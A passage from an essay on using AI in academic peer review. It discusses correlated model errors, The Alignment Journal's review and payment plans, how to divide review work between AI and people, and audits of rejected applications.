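The weighting formula shows what this means for reputation. The earlier evaluator reads for an hour and gives the author's name a weight of 0.8. Suppose an AI review is exactly as accurate as the evaluator's reading and its errors are unrelated to the evaluator's.

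| What the evaluator has | Reputation weight |
|---|---|
| One hour's reading | 0.80 |
| The same, plus one AI review | 0.67 |
| The same, plus ten AI reviews whose errors have a correlation of 0.8 | 0.64 |
| The same, plus ten AI reviews with independent errors | 0.27 |

If the ten reviews made independent mistakes, the evaluator could largely ignore the author's name. But if their errors have an assumed correlation of 0.8, the ten reviews carry only about as much information as 1.2 independent ones. An organiser who orders more reviews from similar models therefore gains hardly any evaluation capacity.

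Shared errors do more harm as one model reviews more of a field. Suppose a good but unusual paper has a 50 per cent chance of acceptance at each of three venues. If the venues make independent mistakes, the chance that at least one accepts it is 87.5 per cent. If all three follow the same model's verdict, the chance stays at 50 per cent however often the author resubmits. A well-known author whose paper the model rejects can post it online and still find readers. For an unknown author the rejections may be final, so a model whose verdicts don't depend on authors' names could still contribute to entrenchment.

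If every venue used the same model, a type of error that the model cannot detect would also pass review at all of them, and perhaps nobody would find out. Human reviewers differ in what they miss, so somebody usually notices the problem in one of the affected papers and warns the rest of the field.

Authors' own use of AI makes this worse. Jayaram, Cohen-Addad and colleagues report in *Retrospective on PAT x ICML 2026 AI Paper Assistant Program* that a Google tool gave authors private feedback on about 4,500 papers before the ICML 2026 deadline. In a survey answered by 869 authors, 31 per cent of those with experimental results said the tool had prompted them to run new experiments, and about 35 per cent of those with theoretical work said it had found a significant gap that took more than an hour to fix.

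These are real improvements, but they leave less for the same model to catch during review. Suppose 100 papers each have a serious flaw and a model reliably finds 64 of them. If the authors run it first and repair those 64, the venue's copy of the model will find nothing wrong with the other 36, and its clean reports will wrongly reassure reviewers. Some authors will also disguise a flaw instead of repairing it. A venue therefore needs people, or at least a very different model, to read papers that have already passed an AI check.

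### The Alignment Journal

Alignment now has a journal that plans to combine paid human review with AI checks. *The Alignment Journal* (MacKinlay, Murfet and colleagues, 2026) announced on 22 October 2026 that anyone could submit. A month earlier, the journal was inviting only selected authors. Its eight senior editors make the scholarly decisions, and charitable funds are paying for its first year. The journal looks for theorems, formal frameworks and conceptual arguments, and rejects most benchmark papers without review, so it has taken on much of the work that is hardest to check.

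The Alignment Journal's home page promises to pay reviewers, with a bonus for early reviews. Its proposed starting schedule pays $100 plus $20 a page, twice that for an excellent review, and another $100 for each week before a four-week deadline. A standard review of a 20-page paper, submitted one week early, would earn $600. The editors consider about $3,000 per paper reasonable. Reviewing ten times as many papers would therefore cost ten times as much, and paying more cannot quickly produce more experts. Payment also doesn't motivate people whose employers or visas forbid them to accept it, including staff at AISI.

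For each accepted paper, one reviewer also writes a "reviewer abstract", which the home page now calls a review summary. It covers the paper's strengths, its weaknesses, its relation to earlier work, and who would benefit from reading it. In a trial run for the proceedings of ODYSSEY, a 2025 alignment conference, the editors told reviewers to describe specific deficiencies so that readers could decide for themselves without relying on anyone's reputation. A good summary gives an unknown author something more informative to show than a bare acceptance, but rejected papers don't get one.

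The Alignment Journal is working on software to check papers before review for errors that an editor can confirm by reading a paragraph or two. If the software proves accurate, the journal may return flagged papers automatically, and authors could resubmit after considering the criticism and fixing any real problems. During review, the journal may also give reviewers a report from a specialised AI service, which costs about $30 a paper. Reviewers would see it only after submitting their own reports, so that it doesn't influence their first impressions.

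Editors will also use language models to suggest reviewers. Standard tools learn which topics are related partly from citations, so they can miss the connection between two groups that study the same problem in different terms and never cite each other. A model that detects the connection could find a competent reviewer for an outsider whom nobody in the usual network knows.

The journal lets reviewers use AI as they like. To keep them careful, it relies on "reputation, trust networks, and track record", which shifts part of the trust from authors to reviewers. It plans to publish reviewers' names by default when it accepts a paper. The editors admit that a reviewer could still unfairly get a good paper rejected without anyone outside the journal learning who did it.

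Authors remain easy to identify because the journal requires them to post a public preprint under their own names. It also lists papers under review and lets researchers volunteer to review them. Reviewers at the web search conference bid more often for papers from famous institutions, and the journal's volunteers may do the same. The editors would need to find reviewers for papers that attract no volunteers.

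### Dividing the work between AI and people

AI reviewers do best when a person can quickly confirm their findings. They are worst at judging importance, as the AAAI comments show and their near-chance accuracy on safety proposals suggests. A venue or fund could divide the work as follows.

| Task | First check | Who decides |
|---|---|---|
| Do the references exist, and are all the files there? | AI | A person, before any accusation |
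| Are the proofs, statistics and code sound? | AI | A person who examines each problem it flags |
| Does the experiment measure what the author claims? | A person | The same person, after reading the AI report |
| Is the work important or new? | Two or more people, separately | People |
| Should the venue reject it? | A person who has read it | People |

The order matters in the third row because a reviewer who sees the AI report first may stop looking after confirming its points, and then both reviews would miss the same problems. The Unjournal's *Research candidates for evaluation*, a tool for choosing which research to evaluate, shows how to prevent this. Its independent-rating view hides all existing scores, including those from AI, until the user has rated the paper.

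A venue can likewise give reviewers a copy without authors' names, record their first judgement, and only then reveal who wrote the paper, for instance to check for conflicts of interest. A fund that has to assess the team can do so at the end and score it separately. Reviewers who look up a preprint will still learn the names, but in the IETF and bidding studies, most of the advantage from an author's name came before anyone had read the work.

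Models also rate papers higher when the author appears to be eminent, so names need to be hidden from AI reviewers too. Deleting the author line is not enough, because acknowledgements, code links and file metadata can reveal who wrote a paper, and a model with web search can find the preprint. Thakkar and colleagues withheld authors' identities from their system. Kim and colleagues let their agents search the web but blocked publishers' sites so they could not find the published paper or its reviews. A venue could block preprint sites in the same way, then test the result by attaching invented eminent and obscure authors to the same papers and checking that the reviews do not change.

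Even a careful division of labour will reject good work, and nobody will notice unless the venue checks its rejections. Suppose a fund turns down 700 of 800 applications after an AI check and a quick human reading. It could draw 60 of the 700 at random, remove the names, mix in some shortlisted applications, and give them to experts who do not know which are which. If the experts would have shortlisted 6 of the 60, the fund has probably missed about 70 good applications, though the number could be from 26 to 144. Finding none would not prove the process sound, since the 700 could still include as many as 34 good applications.

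The NeurIPS experiments showed that experts disagree, which is why the shortlisted applications are there and why a few rejected ones will look good to any new reader. The fund should worry if the experts rate the rejected applications nearly as highly as the shortlisted ones.

To find out whether newcomers suffer most, the fund can draw equal numbers of rejected applications from known and unknown applicants. Sixty applications would be enough to detect only a large difference, so to detect a smaller one the fund would have to combine several rounds or pool its results with other funds. It should also compare the AI's reasons for rejection with the experts' and look for a criticism that recurs across many good applications, which would suggest a shared blind spot. The fund can return any good application the audit finds to the competition, which gives every rejected applicant a small chance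 of a careful reading by someone who does not know their name.
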